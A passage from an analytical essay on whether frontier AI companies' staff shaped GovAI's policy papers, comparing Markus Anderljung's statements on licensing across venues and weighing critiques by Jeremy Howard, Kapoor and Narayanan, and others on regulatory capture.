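The three joint papers include some of the heaviest demands in the table, such as licences, limits on chips and stopping a training run. If developers' staff had been weakening the papers, one would expect lighter demands. But joint papers tend to present such measures as options, while *Coordinated Pausing*, which no developer's employee helped to write, sets out more exactly what should happen and when.

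GovAI does less well in the column on criticism. The grading rubric included no grades, which is what one would expect from researchers who feared losing access to the companies. The researchers also had a decent reason to wait, since only three leading companies had published frameworks and another 13 had promised to do so by February 2025. But others graded companies before then. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 call for a pause, published grades for six companies. Anthropic got the best mark, a C, and Meta got an F.

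*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* is the exception. It criticised a kind of policy that OpenAI had adopted in April 2025, when a new version of its safety framework said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of the paper's authors was still a temporary Research Scholar at GovAI in 2025, so even someone who would soon need another job could criticise the companies' policies under her own name.

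The open-sourcing report shows why counting co-authors can mislead. None of its authors is known to have worked at a frontier developer, yet holding back the most capable models suits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already sell access to their best models without letting customers download them. It would have hurt Meta, which gave its models away. The report may well be right about the danger. But if GovAI's work favours the three companies it knows best, the reason could be what its researchers already believe rather than who edits the drafts.

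Nearly all these papers are about the conditions under which companies should build more powerful models, and few discuss at length whether companies should build them at all. Anderljung gave a reason for this approach in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the effective altruism movement. He thought it would be "really difficult to stop the development of AI in its tracks" because the systems will be so useful. That is a reasonable judgement about politics and money, and many people with no ties to developers share it. But it is also convenient for anyone who wants to work with the companies, and campaigners such as Andrea Miotti reject it.

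### The same author in different company

Anderljung wrote or spoke about licences on three occasions within about six months, with different people each time, so comparing the three gives a rough test for softened wording. The first was the July 2023 paper, which had 23 co-authors, five of them employed by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They warned that licences could be an excessive burden for the systems of the time, and declined in a footnote to say which agency should enforce the rules.

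He was much more direct in the 80,000 Hours interview, published the same month. His "favourite regime" would require a licence to be a frontier developer, another to release a frontier model, and probably a third to train one. He told the interviewer in advance that his co-authors disagreed with some of the views he would give.

The third was the *Lawfare* article of January 2024, which he wrote with one co-author, Anton Korinek. Anderljung and Korinek wanted a new federal body to lead the regulation of frontier AI and suggested placing it in the Department of Commerce. They thought companies might have to prove to a regulator that their riskiest systems were safe enough, and they complained that building an apartment block receives more public oversight than building a frontier model. But they mentioned licences only as one thing that government intervention "may involve".

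So the paper co-written with developers' staff is the most cautious of the three. The podcast was a better guide to Anderljung's own opinion in 2023. The staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have caused the difference, but so may the lawyers, the academics or the number of authors. By January 2024 there had also been a presidential order and a world summit on AI safety, which made firm proposals less risky. If the paper was softened, the authors recommended licences less strongly but kept the idea in.

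### Would licences protect the largest developers?

Licences may protect whoever already has one. Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly another to develop one. To get a development licence, a company might need good protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They compared this licence to the certificates that experimental aircraft need before anyone can test them.

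Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning school fast.ai, published the most detailed attack on the paper within days of its release. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) pointed out that many of the paper's authors were connected to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. Most of his argument does not depend on these connections.

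Howard assumes that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. He argues that a regulator that insists on safety will therefore allow the public to use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while the company's own staff still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, that difference makes a few companies more powerful than everyone else, including the governments meant to control them. Everybody who wants power then tries to steal the model or take over the company. If AI does not become that powerful, Howard thinks licences are unnecessary because ordinary liability law is enough.

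Howard would regulate uses instead. A company that wanted to connect an AI system to a chemical laboratory would have to disclose this, and perhaps pass a safety check first. Anderljung and his co-authors had considered rules for particular sectors but thought these would miss some of the gravest risks. They and Howard disagree partly about whether a model can do serious harm before anyone deploys it. Howard holds that it can't, because a model only calculates numbers, while Anderljung and his co-authors pointed to internal use and theft before release.

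Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, had made a related case against licences in general a month before GovAI's paper came out. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. They argued that any licensing threshold would therefore work for a few years at most before too many people could afford to cross it. Licensing would also leave a handful of companies supplying everyone, so one security flaw could affect thousands of products. They thought the lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture.

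The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile, because licences that governments can't enforce won't do much to protect incumbents. The likely reply is that law-abiding start-ups would obey and criminals would not, so licences would protect incumbents without stopping criminals. Anderljung accepted in the 80,000 Hours interview that weaker copies would eventually spread. He hoped the delay would give society time to prepare, for example by using newer models to defend against older ones. On that view a delay of even a few years is useful, and the remaining question is how much competition would be lost to get it.

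Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that licences could centralise power in the companies that hold them. They also warned of rules "biased towards pro-industry positions" because governments depend on companies for expertise. To limit these risks, they suggested subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market power, and waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry they regulated.

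These remedies answer the economic objection better than they answer Howard's. A subsidy may help a start-up afford a licence. The paper also proposes wide public access to useful, low-risk AI systems, but only developers would still have unrestricted access to the most powerful systems they built. Howard wanted many people to have the full version, and someone who fears that ordinary users could make a biological weapon with it cannot agree to that.

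The authors helped Howard make his case. He thanked Jade Leung of OpenAI and Anderljung for sending him drafts before publication, and gave special thanks to Yonadav Shavit, who had helped him strengthen a critique of Shavit's own paper. The authors in turn thanked Howard, among others, for feedback. This cooperation makes it unlikely that they were trying to favour their employers without the public noticing. It is weaker evidence against the influence of shared assumptions, which people can hold sincerely and defend openly.

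### Who would have paid?

One reply to the charge of favouritism is that licences would have most burdened the companies whose staff co-wrote the paper. Anderljung and Korinek expected frontier models to soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rules would apply to a "handful of well-resourced companies" and hardly affect anyone else. They admitted that the rules might still concentrate the market.

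Suppose getting a licence costs $20 million in staff, tests and security. That adds 4% to the cost of a $500 million model, while a start-up with small models pays nothing. But once the start-up has raised enough money to catch up, it must find the extra $20 million and perhaps wait six months for its first licence, while the licensed companies go on selling. The large companies pay more in total because they train more models, but they still gain if the wait keeps a competitor out.

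Some developers were asking for licensing. In May 2023, two months before the paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon took a similar position, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. These requests weaken the reply considerably. OpenAI's employees were not defying their employer when they helped to write about licences, and a burden that a company publicly requests is poor evidence that its staff were acting against its interests.

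Anderljung thought companies made such requests because careful ones want a minimum standard so that reckless ones can't undercut them, and because some of their leaders sincerely worry about the technology. Neither explanation was that licences might keep newcomers out, which Howard would have suspected first. But Anderljung also had a "cynical take", that companies usually fight regulation until they think it is coming and then welcome it, perhaps to influence the details.

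People outside the industry also supported licences. A poll cited in the 2023 paper found that 52% of Americans favoured advance approval for certain AI systems in January 2022, well before Altman's testimony, and a later survey found 70%. GovAI could have taken the idea from drug and aviation law rather than from OpenAI.

Not all the objections were about incumbents. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell asked whether governments could approve frontier models as they approve medicines, based on experiments the maker has to run. They concluded that this approach, if applied simply, would suit AI's risks badly. Carson Ezell also co-wrote a paper on AI agents with GovAI researchers, so at least one of GovAI's collaborators had doubts about the licensing model.

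### More or less regulation?

Anderljung wrote in his 2021 reply to ofer, under GovAI's announcement, that its policy work had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". This could somewhat reassure someone asking whether DeepMind's involvement would influence GovAI, because an institute that takes no side on regulation is less useful to a company that wants to avoid it.

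The description was out of date within two years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung said his "main ask" when it came to what governments should do most urgently would be "proper regulation" of frontier models. According to GovAI, its researchers proposed a new British regulator for advanced AI in 2025, with flexible, principles-based rules, and one of them said close supervision of developers could be a good way to manage risks while allowing innovation.

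GovAI's researchers have also written about what regulation can't do. In 2024 they examined when restricting a model's capabilities is justified, and argued that society will have to adapt as more people get access to advanced AI. GovAI planned further work on whether strict rules would drive companies abroad. But most of its work on regulation now starts from the view that governments should regulate frontier developers, and concentrates on how they should do it.

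This change happened while Allan Dafoe was at DeepMind and still president of GovAI. If DeepMind wanted GovAI to oppose regulation, it failed. A tilt towards rules that large developers could accept is harder to exclude, since an institute that talks to those developers every week will learn which rules those are. Supervision and flexible principles fit that description better than licences do, but a researcher might also sensibly propose them after seeing how much opposition licences provoked and how quickly the technology changes.

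The wider debate moved in a similar direction. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that the law should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House's science office, and he was not really part of GovAI's circle. Yet the proposal overlaps with the developer licence that Anderljung favoured in 2023, which suggests that people can arrive at this kind of rule without GovAI's ties.

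Anderljung also wrote in 2021 that GovAI seldom praised specific actors. That may have proved more accurate than the rest of his description, but in these ten papers GovAI's researchers seldom criticized individual companies either.
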